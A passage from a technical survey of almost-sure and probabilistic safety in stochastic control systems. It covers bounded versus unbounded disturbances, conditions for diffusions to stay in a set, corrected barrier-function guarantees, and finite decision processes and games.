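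One of their examples has two coordinates, and its distance r from the origin follows

r(k+1) = |0.5 + (0.4 + r(k)²)d(k)| r(k).

The system is safe while the distance r is at most 1. The disturbance d can take any value between −1 and 1, but its standard deviation is only 0.07. In the worst case, d = 1, r grows whenever r² is more than 0.1. The largest robust invariant set is therefore a disk that covers 10% of the safe area. With typical disturbances, though, r roughly halves at each step, even from well outside this disk.

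With ε = 0.03 and η = 0.001, the formula requires 1,528 samples. The calculation took about three minutes and certified 86.9% of the safe area. The guaranteed probability is 97% for states with K = 1, 86% for K = 5 and 63% for K = 15. An earlier method that covers only finite horizons certified almost the whole area, but its bound falls by 3% with each step and is below 5% after 100 steps.

The new bounds can also be very conservative. From r = 0.45, the procedure guarantees a 94% probability of staying safe forever. A direct calculation from the known distribution shows that the system enters the inner disk on the first step with probability above 99.9999%. Most of the gap comes from having only 1,528 samples and no knowledge of the distribution.

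The procedure does not need the largest robust invariant set, which is difficult to compute exactly. In a model of two interacting species, replacing a robust invariant set that covers 65.6% of the safe area with one that covers 11.6% reduced the certified share only from 93.7% to 89.1%.

### How much the worst case costs

Wu and colleagues compared their procedure with a worst-case barrier method on nine systems. The table gives the share of the safe set that each method certified for five of these systems, averaged over three runs.

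| System | Safe for every disturbance | Safe forever with probability at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Two interacting species | 78.6% | 88.9% |
| Nonlinear oscillator | 29.9% | 57.0% |
| Jet engine | 65.0% | 89.0% |
| Spinning rigid body | 79.0% | 96.4% |
| Optical cavity | 64.8% | 97.2% |

The figures in the last column hold with 99.9% confidence. Across all nine systems, accepting a failure probability of up to 20% enlarged the certified region by a factor of between 1.11 and 4.3. The largest gain was in the two-coordinate example above.

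These figures probably overstate how conservative worst-case design is in many applications. In the five systems with centered, truncated Gaussian noise, the bound lies between 11 and 50 standard deviations from the mean, and a bound closer to typical disturbances would narrow the gap. When Wu and colleagues tried four distributions with the same support on the two-species model, the worst-case region stayed the same, while more concentrated noise generally gave larger probabilistic regions. Some of the gap also comes from the numerical search. Only two of the nine systems have a formula for the largest robust invariant set, and in the other seven the worst-case method may have failed to find it.

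A loose bound can also make a safe system seem impossible to keep safe. Suppose the lane disturbance never exceeds 0.2 and the input can reach 0.25, so that the whole lane is robust invariant. A designer who assumes disturbances up to 0.3 will find no robust invariant set. A bound that is too small is more dangerous, because the real system can then violate the guarantee.

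## Whether real disturbances are bounded

Robust invariant sets guarantee safety forever, but only if the disturbance has a bound and the designer knows that bound. Engineers disagree about how often disturbances in real systems are physically bounded and how often a designer can know the bound.

### Arguments for assuming a bound

A gust has finite energy, so it can't push a vehicle arbitrarily hard. A faulty motor can't exceed its maximum force. If a sensor's reading and the true value both lie within a fixed range, the error can't exceed the width of that range. On this view, the infinite tails of Gaussian noise have no physical meaning, and engineers accept them because the rest of the curve is convenient.

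De Franciscis and d'Onofrio (2012) take roughly this position in *Spatio-temporal Bounded Noises, and transitions induced by them*. They accept that Gaussian noise is often the best approximation, because the central limit theorem makes the sum of many small independent effects roughly Gaussian. But they object that its infinite range can give physical quantities impossible values. For example, the level of an antitumor drug fluctuates during continuous infusion. If a model uses Gaussian noise for these fluctuations, the drug can have a positive probability of increasing the number of tumor cells, which they call absurd.

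The central limit theorem is also much less accurate in the tails than near the center. Suppose the disturbance in the running example is the sum of twelve independent pushes, each uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. Its standard deviation is still 0.2, and it falls within one standard deviation of zero 67.9% of the time, compared with 68.3% for a Gaussian. But its magnitude cannot exceed 1.2, and it exceeds 1 with probability 4.2 × 10⁻⁹, about 1/137 of the Gaussian probability.

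Gaussian noise also simplifies the mathematics. In a linear system with Gaussian noise, the uncertainty about the state stays Gaussian, so a Kalman filter (the standard method for estimating a state from noisy measurements) only has to track a mean and a covariance matrix. Bounded noise is harder to analyze. De Franciscis and d'Onofrio point out that even a model with a single variable needs at least one more equation to describe bounded noise.

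*qNoise* (2018), which presents software for generating random noise, similarly argues that physical noise is bounded because very large fluctuations are strongly suppressed. Strong suppression does not establish a bound, because a Gaussian distribution also strongly suppresses large fluctuations but still gives them nonzero probability. Whether a system can stay safe forever depends on whether that probability is exactly zero.

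Some papers assume that disturbances are bounded because their methods need a bound. That is a good reason to study bounded disturbances, but it isn't evidence that real ones are bounded. In *On The Inherent Distributional Robustness of Stochastic and Nominal Model Predictive Control*, McAllister and Rawlings (2023) assume a bound because they consider rejecting an unbounded disturbance with a limited input an ill-posed problem. *Measured-state conditioned recursive feasibility for stochastic model predictive control* (Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene, 2024) explains that, in model predictive control, the assumption helps to ensure that the controller can always find another valid plan.

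### Arguments against relying on one

A bound helps only if it is small enough for the controller to handle. The sum of twelve pushes is bounded by 1.2, but the lane markings are at −1 and 1, so the vehicle is still certain to leave its lane eventually. This takes about 277 days on average, compared with two days under Gaussian noise.

The designer also has to know the bound. Hokayem, Chatterjee and Lygeros (2009), in *On Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Bounded Control Inputs*, agree that disturbances are unlikely to be unbounded in practice, but say that fixing a bound in advance seems to demand "considerable insight". Their controller needs no such bound. It clips each measured disturbance before responding to it, so the input stays within its limits however large the disturbance is. For systems that settle on their own without input or noise, they prove that the variance of the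 state stays bounded. This is weaker than safety, since a state with bounded variance can still leave any given set.

A cautious designer could choose a very large bound, but *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (2018) notes that methods based on a bound become more conservative as the bound gets looser.

Fiacchini and colleagues go further and call the assumption "just not realistic" in many practical situations. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, write that known bounds are uncommon in practice. They add that potentially unbounded disturbances arise naturally when a robot estimates its position with a Kalman filter or with SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), in which it builds a map while locating itself on it.

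SLAM is a better example of unbounded error than the Kalman filter, whose unbounded errors come from the Gaussian noise its designer assumed. With bounded noise, a stable linear filter would have bounded errors too. In SLAM, a robot that mistakes one corridor for another can be wrong by the whole distance between them, however accurate its sensors are. The size of the building limits this error, but that limit is too large to be useful for staying in a lane.

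Modeling errors are also hard to bound. Cosner and colleagues tested their method on a simulated four-legged robot walking along a narrow path, and used the disturbance to represent the gap between a simplified model of the robot and a detailed one. The physical limits on gusts and motors do little to bound this gap. Faults that nobody thought to model are even harder to bound.

### What wind measurements show

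In April 1996, a three-second gust reached 113.3 meters per second on Barrow Island, Australia, during tropical cyclone Olivia. A committee of the World Meteorological Organization verified the measurement, which broke the record of 103.3 meters per second set at Mount Washington in the United States in 1934 (Courtney, Buchan and colleagues, 2012). The old record, for gusts outside tornadoes, had stood for 62 years, according to the American Meteorological Society's blog. Because the force of wind grows with the square of its speed, the Barrow Island gust exerted about 20% more force than the Mount Washington gust.

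Australia's Bureau of Meteorology says the reading was at first regarded as suspect. If an engineer discards readings because they look impossibly large, the remaining data can seem to support a bound that the discarded readings exceed.

Ordinary wind doesn't fit the Gaussian model either. *Wind Energy and the Turbulent Nature of the Atmospheric Boundary Layer* (2012) compares measured changes in wind speed over three seconds with a Gaussian of the same standard deviation. The Gaussian underestimates the probability of a seven-standard-deviation change by a factor of ten million. It also allows wind speeds that are physically impossible.

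Wind speed must have some physical maximum, so those who argue that real disturbances are bounded are probably right about the physics. But a guarantee requires a specific number, and the engineers who doubt that anyone knows a usable bound also have a strong case.

### A tiny chance of a jump

The exact probability of extreme disturbances matters because a very slight change to the model can completely change the probability of staying safe forever. Tkachev and Abate show this by modifying a system that, from some starting states, stays safe forever with probability one. In the modified system, the state has probability δ at each step of jumping to a random position instead of moving normally. The new position is independent of the old one and is unsafe with positive probability q.

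For small δ, the two systems are almost identical over one step, since the expected next value of any function that stays between −1 and 1 differs by at most 2δ. But the changed system fails with probability at least δq on every step, from any state. The earlier survival bound therefore applies, and the probability of staying safe forever falls from one to zero, however small δ is.

Suppose δ is 10⁻¹² and every jump is unsafe. At ten steps a second, a jump happens about once in 3,200 years on average, and the chance of one during an hour's drive is 3.6 × 10⁻⁸. Nobody would notice jumps this rare in a test, but they make it impossible to stay safe forever.

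Tkachev and Abate use the argument to explain a limit of numerical methods. These methods replace the true system with a slightly different one, for instance by dividing the states into a grid. The resulting error in the safety probability can be kept small over a fixed number of steps, but a small error per step does not generally guarantee a small error over an infinite horizon.

The argument doesn't apply if some safe states are free of the risk. For example, if the jump represents a fault that can only happen while the vehicle is moving, a vehicle that stops permanently may avoid it.

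Other properties are much less sensitive to errors in the assumed distribution. McAllister and Rawlings prove that, for the predictive controllers they study, small errors cause only a small loss of expected performance. They don't extend this result to hard limits on the state. A disturbance outside the modeled set could violate such limits, so they replace the limits with penalties in the objective that the controller minimizes.

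### Cutting off the Gaussian's tails

The same thing happens in reverse when a designer removes a small probability. *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* (2017) suggests truncating normal distributions so that methods for bounded disturbances apply. In the running example, the designer could cut the Gaussian at four standard deviations, or ±0.8, and rescale the rest so that its total probability is one. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Here, the distance between the original and truncated distributions equals the removed probability, 6.3 × 10⁻⁵.

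Truncating the noise lowers the vehicle's mean squared distance from the middle by only 0.1%, but under the policy u = −x, it makes staying safe forever certain instead of impossible. Over a minute of driving, the failure probability is zero with the truncated noise and only 0.03% with the original, and the gap widens on longer drives.

A hard guarantee for truncated noise gives a probabilistic guarantee for the real noise over a limited time. The hard guarantee can fail only if some disturbance exceeds the cut-off, and over N steps the probability of this is at most N times the probability of exceeding it on one step. With a cut-off at five standard deviations, the failure probability over an hour is at most about 2%, but at four the bound is above one and so guarantees nothing.

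Simulated Gaussian noise is truncated as well. The Box-Muller method, a common way to generate it, takes two random numbers U₁ and U₂ that are uniform between 0 and 1 and computes

√(−2 ln U₁) cos(2πU₂).

If the computer stores U₁ with 53 binary digits, the smallest positive value is 2⁻⁵³, and the simulated disturbance can't exceed about 8.6 standard deviations. That is about 1.7 in the running example, so a simulated vehicle can still leave its lane. If the standard deviation were 0.1, it never could, even though failure is eventually certain under the Gaussian model. The model predicts a failure about once in 200 trillion years, so no simulation would be long enough to reveal the discrepancy.

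### Bounds estimated from data

Data can rule out a particular bound. With the original Gaussian noise, a disturbance beyond ±0.8 (four standard deviations) occurs about every 26 minutes, so an hour of measurements has a 90% chance of showing that a cut-off there is wrong. But no finite set of measurements can rule out every bound, because the designer can always choose a cut-off just above the largest disturbance observed so far.

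The vehicle first fails when a disturbance first exceeds 1. Every record from before then is consistent with noise that never exceeds 1, and so with a vehicle that is safe forever. Data can't establish a bound, because a larger disturbance that is unlikely enough would almost certainly not appear in the record.

If a designer still takes the largest measured disturbance as the bound, a later disturbance may exceed it. Suppose the disturbances are independent and come from the same continuous distribution. Each of the first k + 1 disturbances is equally likely to be the largest, so the last one exceeds the previous k with probability 1/(k + 1). Likewise, the largest disturbance in two hours is as likely to come in the second hour as in the first, so there is a 50% chance that a disturbance in the second hour will exceed a bound taken from the first.

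What the designer has estimated is a *quantile*, a level that the disturbance exceeds with some small probability. Mestres and colleagues use a definition that makes the limitation explicit. To estimate a level that the disturbance exceeds with probability at most δ, they sort the k samples, add infinity at the end of the list, and take the entry at position

⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 samples and δ = 1%, this is the 990th smallest sample. With δ = 0.1%, it is the largest sample. For any smaller δ, the formula returns infinity, since 999 samples can't support a finite answer without further assumptions. A true bound would need δ = 0, for which the formula returns infinity however many samples there are.

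Adding a safety margin helps only if the designer knows something about the shape of the distribution. For example, if the disturbance is uniform between −W and W, a value 1% above the largest magnitude in 1,000 samples has only about a 0.005% chance of being below W. If the disturbance is Gaussian, no margin produces a bound, because the disturbance can exceed any finite value.

Wind also violates the assumption that samples are independent. *On the statistics of wind gusts* reports that the waiting times between strong gusts follow a power law, similar to that for earthquakes. Very long quiet spells are therefore much more common than if gusts came independently at a constant rate. A designer who measures the wind during one of these spells can collect many samples and still get a bound that the next storm exceeds.

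## When a diffusion can stay in a set forever

The systems in the previous sections move in steps, so one large disturbance can carry them from the middle of the safe set to the outside. In continuous time, engineers often model noise as Brownian motion, whose path has no jumps. A system driven by it must reach the boundary before it can leave the safe set, so whether it can stay inside forever depends on what happens near the boundary.

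Such a system follows a *stochastic differential equation*:

dX = b(X, u)dt + σ(X, u)dW.

X is the state, u is the input and W is Brownian motion, which changes over any period of length t by a Gaussian amount with mean zero and variance t, independently of the past. The *drift* b is the average velocity of the state, and σ sets the strength and direction of the noise. If there are several independent Brownian motions, σ is a matrix with one column for each. The solution X is a *diffusion*. The lane example becomes

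dx = u dt + s dW,

and s² = 0.4 gives the noise the same variance over a tenth of a second as before.

Over a short time t, the drift moves the state by an amount proportional to t, but the noise typically moves it by an amount proportional to √t, which is much larger. In a ten-thousandth of a second, a drift of 1 moves the vehicle by 0.0001, and the noise typically moves it by about 0.006. The state can therefore stay in the set forever only if the noise stops pushing it across the boundary or the drift grows without limit near the boundary.

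### Viable and invariant sets

Bardi and Cesaroni, in *Almost sure stabilizability of controlled degenerate diffusions*, call a closed set *viable* if, from every state in it, some control keeps the system in the set forever with probability one. Da Prato and Frankowska, in *Invariance of Stochastic Control Systems with Deterministic Arguments*, call a set *invariant* if every control keeps the system there in this way. Viable and invariant sets are the continuous-time versions of weakly and strongly absorbing sets, respectively.

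Suppose the noise is proportional to the vehicle's sideways speed, so that dx = u dt + 0.5u dW. The lane is viable because setting u = 0 stops both the drift and the noise, but it isn't invariant because a constant input of u = 1 can drive the vehicle out of the lane.

### Conditions at the boundary

By Nagumo's theorem, a system without noise can stay in a closed set if, roughly, its velocity at the boundary never has to point outward. *Stochastic Viability and Invariance* (Aubin and Da Prato, 1990) extended the theorem to stochastic equations on closed convex sets. The extension isn't straightforward, because a Brownian path has no velocity.

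If the boundary is smooth, Itô's formula (the chain rule for diffusions) gives the condition. Let h be a smooth function of the state that is positive inside the set, zero on the boundary and negative outside, with a nonzero gradient ∇h on the boundary. Write ∇²h for its matrix of second derivatives and σⱼ for column j of σ. Then

dh(X) = (∇h·b + ½ Σⱼ σⱼ·∇²h σⱼ)dt + Σⱼ (∇h·σⱼ)dWⱼ.

For the system to stay in the set, two things have to hold at every boundary point:

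1. ∇h·σⱼ is zero for every j, so the noise acts only along the boundary.
2. The expression multiplying dt is at least zero, so h isn't falling on average.

The second-derivative term is there because a small step along a tangent changes h if the boundary is curved. Another way to write this term uses only first derivatives. Since ∇h·σⱼ is zero all along the boundary, its derivative in the direction σⱼ is zero too. Writing out that derivative shows that the second condition is the same as requiring the corrected drift

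b − ½ Σⱼ Dσⱼ σⱼ

not to point outward, where Dσⱼ is the matrix of first derivatives of σⱼ. This is the *Stratonovich drift*. It needs no second derivatives of the boundary, so it also works for sets with corners.

Da Prato and Frankowska describe an earlier theorem by Doss that makes the condition easier to interpret. The theorem compares the original system with a new one in which the Stratonovich drift replaces b and an adversary replaces the noise. The adversary can push as hard as he likes, but only in the directions in which the noise acts. The original system stays in the set with probability one exactly when the new system stays there whatever the adversary does. Almost-sure safety and sure safety are therefore equivalent here, as they were for closed sets in discrete time.

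Doss assumed that σ has three bounded derivatives. Da Prato and Frankowska need only one bounded derivative that doesn't change too abruptly. They also extend the result to controlled systems, where invariance requires both boundary conditions to hold for every input.

Viability requires a suitable input only at each boundary point. Bardi and Cesaroni use a theorem by Bardi and Jensen, who test the set with smooth functions that are zero at the boundary point and, to second order, nonnegative on the nearby part of the set. For each function, some input must make its expected rate of change at that point nonnegative. Some of these functions curve downward arbitrarily sharply across the boundary. If the noise acts across the boundary, this curvature lowers their expected rate of change by more than any bounded drift can offset. The controller therefore needs an input for which the noise doesn't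 act across the boundary.

Da Prato and Frankowska show that when the drift and noise are bounded and continuous, the noise can't act across the boundary at a point if even one solution starting there stays in the set.

Constant noise rules out every bounded safe set when the drift is limited, because the noise pushes straight out at the point of the set farthest in the noise's direction. Bardi and Cesaroni reach a related conclusion about holding a system near a point. If a controller can, with probability one, keep the state as close to the point as desired by starting close enough, some input must make both the drift and the noise zero at that point.

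### Noise along a circle

Suppose the state has to stay in the disk of radius 1, and the noise always pushes at right angles to the line from the center, with strength s|X|. Itô's formula gives

d|X|² = (2X·b + s²|X|²)dt.

The equation for the distance from the center has no dW term, so the distance changes smoothly. At the edge, where |X| = 1, the state stays in the disk if the inward drift is at least s²/2. This drift has to offset the outward movement caused by the circle's curvature. A small step of length d along a tangent ends at distance √(1 + d²) from the center, or about d²/2 outside the disk. Over a short time t, the mean of d² is about s²t, so the noise moves the state outward at an average rate of about s²/2.

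With s = 0.5, an inward drift of 0.125 at the edge is enough to keep the state in the disk. With no drift, |X|² grows as e^(0.25t), so a state that starts at radius 0.5 leaves the disk after 5.5 seconds on every run, even though its path is random.

If the system instead has to stay *outside* the disk, the same noise carries the state away from the disk, so the state stays outside even with a drift of up to s²/2 towards it. Abi Jaber, Bouchard and Illand (2018), in *Stochastic invariance of closed sets with non-Lipschitz coefficients*, find the same contrast in examples where the region is bounded by a parabola. The drift there has to point inward if the region is convex, but may point outward if it isn't.

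### Noise that fades at the boundary

The *square-root process* is a common model of quantities that can't be negative, such as interest rates:

dX = b(X)dt + η√X dW,

where η is a positive constant. The noise weakens as X approaches zero and vanishes at zero. Earlier theorems based on the Stratonovich drift don't cover this process, because the slope of √X is infinite at zero.

Abi Jaber and colleagues avoid the problem by differentiating the covariance matrix C = σσᵀ instead of σ. Here C = η²X, which has constant slope η². Their drift correction counts only the directions in which the noise is active at the boundary point. There is no noise at zero, so the correction is zero there, and X can stay at or above zero forever exactly when b(0) ≥ 0. Including the inactive direction would require b(0) ≥ η²/2, which is too strict.

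(They call a set invariant if at least one solution from each starting point stays in it. This differs from Da Prato and Frankowska's definition because an equation with such irregular noise can have several solutions.)

The stricter inequality, b(0) ≥ η²/2, is *Feller's condition*. It is correct for a different requirement, which is that a process starting above zero never reaches zero. If b(0) is positive but smaller than η²/2, the process can touch zero but not go below it. A designer therefore has to decide whether the boundary itself is safe.

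Abi Jaber and colleagues also treat an interval whose noise fades at both ends. Rescaled to the lane, their equation with a central target is

dx = −κx dt + η√(1 − x²) dW.

The vehicle never leaves the lane for any κ ≥ 0, and never touches the markings if κ ≥ η² and it starts between them. If the noise in the middle is as strong as before (η² = 0.4), κ = 0.4 is enough, and the input never exceeds 0.4. Limited steering can therefore keep the vehicle safe forever if the noise fades to zero fast enough as the vehicle nears the markings. Such fading is plausible for a population or a concentration, whose fluctuations can shrink as it approaches zero, but not for wind gusts, which don't depend on how close a car is to a lane marking.

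### States with infinitely many coordinates

Some states, such as the temperature at every point of a rod, take infinitely many numbers to describe. *Stochastic Invariance in Infinite Dimension Beyond Lipschitz Coefficients* (Abi Jaber and Tappe, 2026) extends the boundary conditions to such systems. The conditions still require that the noise act only along the boundary and that the corrected drift not point outward.

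They prove this in two cases. In the first, the infinite-dimensional counterpart of C is smooth and the noise acts in only finitely many directions at each state in the set. In the second, σ itself is smooth, and the noise can act in infinitely many directions.

Both versions assume that every closed and bounded part of the safe set is compact. This always holds when the state has finitely many coordinates, but with infinitely many it excludes some natural safe sets, such as the set of all states of size at most 1, which is closed and bounded but not compact.

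### A drift that grows without limit

If the noise does act across the boundary, the drift has to grow as the state approaches it. Let h now be the distance from the boundary, and suppose that

dh = (γ/h)dt + dW.

The drift pushes the state away from the boundary, and the constant γ sets its strength. *Feller's test* determines whether h can reach zero. It uses a function S(h), called the *scale function*, whose expected value doesn't change as h moves. By Itô's formula, S must satisfy

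(γ/h)S′ + ½S″ = 0,

so S′ can be taken as h^(−2γ). If h lies between two levels a and c, the probability of reaching the lower level a before c is

(S(c) − S(h)) / (S(c) − S(a)).

As a tends to zero, S(a) has a finite limit if γ is less than 1/2, so the probability of reaching the boundary is positive. If γ is at least 1/2, S(a) tends to minus infinity and the probability is zero.

If the state starts at distance 0.5 from the boundary, its probability of reaching the boundary before distance 1 is 50% with no drift, 29% with γ = 0.25, 13% with γ = 0.4 and 1.4% with γ = 0.49. At γ = 0.5 the probability is zero, but the state still has a 10% chance of coming within 0.001 of the boundary before reaching distance 1, and a 5% chance of coming within 0.000001.

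Feller's condition for the square-root process, b(0) ≥ η²/2, is equivalent to γ ≥ ½ after a change of variable. The rescaled process Y = 2√X/η has unit noise and, near zero, a drift of approximately γ/Y, where γ = 2b(0)/η² − ½.

*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) applies Feller's test to other rates of growth, where the drift divided by the squared noise strength is γ/hᵖ. If p is greater than 1, the state never reaches the boundary for any positive γ. If p is less than 1 and the noise strength stays above some positive level, the state reaches the boundary with positive probability, however large γ is. For example, a drift of 1/√h with unit noise grows without limit near the boundary, but too slowly to guarantee that the state never reaches it. Starting from distance 0.5, the state has a 15% chance of reaching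 the boundary before distance 1.

So and colleagues also state that, whenever the state cannot reach the boundary, h stays above some positive level on almost every run. Their calculation supports this only for p = 1 and γ above 1/2, when the state eventually moves away from the boundary permanently. For p = 1 and γ = 1/2, and for every p above 1, it shows that h comes arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it.

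### A mistaken guarantee

Many engineers design safe controllers with barrier functions, which the earlier section on bounded disturbances introduced in discrete time. In continuous time without noise, a *zero barrier function* h is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and the controller keeps the rate of change of h at or above −h. Then h shrinks no faster than e^(−t) and never reaches zero.

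In 2021, Andrew Clark published a theorem that extended this to diffusions. He claimed that the system stays safe with probability one if the *expected* rate of change of h is at least −h. A later paper by So and colleagues, including Clark, showed that this is false. Their counterexample is Brownian motion with no control, dx = dW, with the safe set x ≥ 0 and h(x) = x. The expected rate of change of h is zero, which is at least −h throughout the safe set, so the theorem would guarantee safety. But Brownian motion starting at 1 has a 32% chance of going below zero within one second and a 92% chance within 100 seconds.

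The error was in a proof by induction. Clark chose a level θ, split time into intervals at the successive moments when h crosses it, and proved a lower bound on h over each interval in turn. This proves the bound for all time only if the intervals together cover all time. But a Brownian path that reaches θ crosses it again infinitely often within any period that immediately follows, however short. All the crossing times in the proof are therefore the same moment, and the induction doesn't prove the bound after it.

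In *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, Nishimura and Hoshino (2022) had already noticed that Clark's theorem contradicted another published result, in which the same kind of system leaves the safe set with positive probability. In their later correction, So and colleagues listed five papers that had used the false guarantee.

Clark had also proposed *reciprocal barrier functions*, which tend to infinity at the boundary. The simplest is B = 1/h. His proof for these relied on the same induction, but the result still holds. After failing to repair the original proof or find a counterexample, So and colleagues gave a new proof based on local time, which measures how much time a path spends near a given level.

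A shorter argument shows why a function of this kind works. Suppose the expected growth rate of B is never above some constant c. If the process stops when B first reaches a level K, the mean of B at time t is at most B(0) + ct. By Markov's inequality, the probability that B has reached K by time t is at most

(B(0) + ct)/K.

The system can reach the boundary only if B passes every level K. Since the bound tends to zero as K grows, the probability of reaching the boundary by time t is zero. This is true for every t, so the system stays safe forever with probability one.

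So and colleagues then used B = 1/h to correct the condition on h. Let μ be the expected rate of change of h, and ν the strength of the noise in h. The new condition is

μ − ν²/h ≥ −h²α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The right-hand side vanishes at the boundary, so the drift there has to be roughly ν²/h or more. With unit noise and a drift of γ/h, this means γ ≥ 1, twice what Feller's test requires. The corrected condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. The gap comes from the choice of B. In a lane where h is at most 1, using B = −ln h in the argument above brings the requirement down to γ ≥ 1/2.

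Nishimura and Hoshino construct a controller of this kind for an interval. For the lane, it is

u = −(πs²/2) tan(πx/2),

which close to a marking is about s² divided by the distance. With s² = 0.4, the input is 0.6 halfway to the marking, 4 at x = 0.9, and 40 at x = 0.99, measured in half-lane widths per second. In the long run the vehicle spends only about a seventh of a second per day within 0.01 of a marking, but during that time the controller needs inputs of 40 and above.

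### Limited and sampled inputs

Real actuators can't supply unbounded inputs. Suppose the input in the lane example lies between −U and U, so the controller can move the vehicle by at most U in one second. If the noise moves it by more than U + 2 to one side in that second, the vehicle leaves the lane whatever the controller does. This has a positive probability that doesn't depend on the state or the policy, so the survival bound for discrete time applies and the vehicle eventually leaves the lane with probability 1.

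By the same argument, any policy that keeps the vehicle in the lane forever must, with probability one, eventually exceed every fixed limit on its inputs.

Even so, a stronger actuator helps a great deal. If the vehicle starts in the middle and always steers towards it at full speed, the average time before it leaves the lane is

(1/U)((e^(5U) − 1)/(5U) − 1)

seconds. That is 28 seconds for U = 1, 18 minutes for U = 2, 70 days for U = 4 and 18 years for U = 5.

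Nishimura and Hoshino also study limited inputs and state a lower bound on the probability of staying safe for all time. Their proof covers only one excursion into the zone near the boundary. In a bounded safe set with constant noise, the system keeps returning to that zone until it fails, so no positive lower bound can hold for all time.

Digital controllers are also limited because they hold each input constant until the next sample. With ten samples a second and no limit on the input, the vehicle's positions at the sampling times follow the discrete-time running example, so the vehicle fails in each interval with probability at least 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. The true probability is higher because the vehicle can also cross a marking and return between samples. At a hundred samples a second, the lower bound falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁶ but is still positive.

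Holding an input can also make a steep controller dangerous. At x = 0.99, Nishimura and Hoshino's controller sets an input of about −40. Holding that input for a tenth of a second would move the vehicle four half-lane widths, far beyond the opposite marking.

In many machines, disturbances act on the velocity and affect the position only indirectly, as when a gust accelerates a car sideways. Even so, the car can't be guaranteed to stay in its lane if its steering force is limited. The noise can, with positive probability, build up more sideways velocity than the controller can cancel before the car reaches the lane marking. To prevent this, the controller would have to keep the velocity below a limit that depends on the remaining distance, but the noise acts directly on the velocity and can push it past that limit.

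## Almost-sure safety in finite decision processes and games

If a system has finitely many states, a computer can work out exactly which of them allow almost-sure safety. The result depends only on which transition probabilities are zero.

A *Markov decision process* describes such a system. It has finite sets of states and actions. When the controller chooses action a in state s, the system moves to state t with a probability P(t | s, a) that depends only on s, a and t.

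For example, we can divide the lane into four zones by distance from the middle, with zone 0 in the middle and zone 3 next to the markings. A fifth state, "out", means that the vehicle has left the lane. The controller can steer back towards the middle or hold its course. The road surface gets worse towards the edges, so steering back sometimes fails there. The table gives the possible next states and their probabilities.

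| State | Steer back | Hold course |
|---|---|---|
| Zone 0 | zone 0 (1) | zone 0 (0.8), zone 1 (0.2) |
| Zone 1 | zone 0 (1) | zone 1 (0.8), zone 2 (0.2) |
| Zone 2 | zone 1 (0.9), zone 3 (0.1) | zone 2 (0.8), zone 3 (0.2) |
| Zone 3 | zone 2 (0.99), out (0.01) | zone 3 (0.8), out (0.2) |
| Out | out (1) | out (1) |

A *stochastic game* adds an opponent whose actions also affect the next state. The controller's policy has to be safe whatever the opponent does. The opponent can represent influences with no known probabilities, such as the decisions of other drivers. A game is *turn-based* if at most one player has a choice in each state, and *concurrent* if both can choose at the same time.

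### Why the probabilities don't matter

In these finite models, a policy that is almost surely safe is also surely safe. If some possible run under the policy leaves the safe set, it does so after finitely many steps. Each action and transition up to that point has positive probability, and a product of finitely many positive numbers is positive. The policy therefore fails with positive probability, so it isn't almost surely safe. The same proof works for games, because the opponent can choose the actions that make the unsafe run possible.

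The proof doesn't work for goals that the system has to reach, because a run that never reaches its goal doesn't fail at any finite step. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007), in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, give the example of a player who throws snowballs at one of two windows while the opponent stands behind one of them. If the thrower picks a window by tossing a coin, each throw hits with probability 1/2, so the thrower eventually hits with probability one. But an endless series of misses is possible, so the thrower isn't sure to hit.

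Almost-sure safety therefore depends only on the graph of possible transitions. In the example, changing the 0.01 in zone 3 to 10⁻¹² would make the vehicle much safer there, but it wouldn't change which states allow almost-sure safety.

### Removing states

The algorithm starts with all the safe states. In each round, it removes every state where every action could lead outside the remaining set, and it stops when a round removes nothing. This is the finite version of the procedure for continuous states in the section on bounded disturbances.

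In the example, the algorithm starts with zones 0 to 3:

1. From zone 3, both actions may lead out of the lane, so the first round removes zone 3.
2. From zone 2, both actions may lead to zone 3, so the second round removes zone 2.
3. From zone 1, steering back leads only to zone 0. From zone 0, neither action can lead beyond zone 1. The third round removes nothing, and the algorithm stops.

The vehicle can therefore stay safe forever from zones 0 and 1. It can take either action in zone 0, but it has to steer back in zone 1. The controller needs no memory, since the current zone determines which actions are safe.

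Chatterjee and Henzinger's *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games* says that the time needed to find these states grows linearly with the size of the graph. An algorithm can achieve this by working backwards from each state it removes and keeping count of the actions that remain safe in every other state.

In a game, the algorithm removes a state if, for every action of the controller, the opponent has an action that may lead outside the remaining set. Choosing actions at random doesn't help the controller, as in the section on unbounded noise.

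Every state that the algorithm removes has a minimum risk of failure that no policy can avoid. In zone 2, every action leads to zone 3 with probability at least 0.1, and in zone 3, every action leads out of the lane with probability at least 0.01. The failure probability from zone 2 is therefore at least 0.001 under every policy. In a concurrent game, the opponent can create a similar minimum risk by choosing actions at random, since each choice then has some chance of endangering the controller.

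Because of this minimum risk, the controller can't bring the failure probability arbitrarily close to zero from a removed state. The sure, almost-sure and limit-sure notions of safety are therefore equivalent in finite games, including the team games that Brice and colleagues study.

### Some chance of staying safe

A positive probability of staying safe forever requires much less. In a Markov decision process, the controller only needs some chance of safely reaching a state that the algorithm kept. A computer can find all the starting states that allow this by beginning with the kept states and repeatedly adding any safe state with an action that may lead into the set.

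In the example, this adds zone 2 and then zone 3. Let r and e be the highest probabilities of staying safe forever from zones 2 and 3. The best policy steers back in both zones, so

r = 0.9 + 0.1e and e = 0.99r.

This gives r ≈ 99.9% and e ≈ 98.9%. These values depend on the probabilities in the table, but whether they are above zero depends only on the graph.

If the controller can't reach a kept state from where it starts, it repeatedly faces the minimum risk of failure. Failure is then certain, by the survival bound in the section on unbounded noise.

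### Near-certainty without certainty

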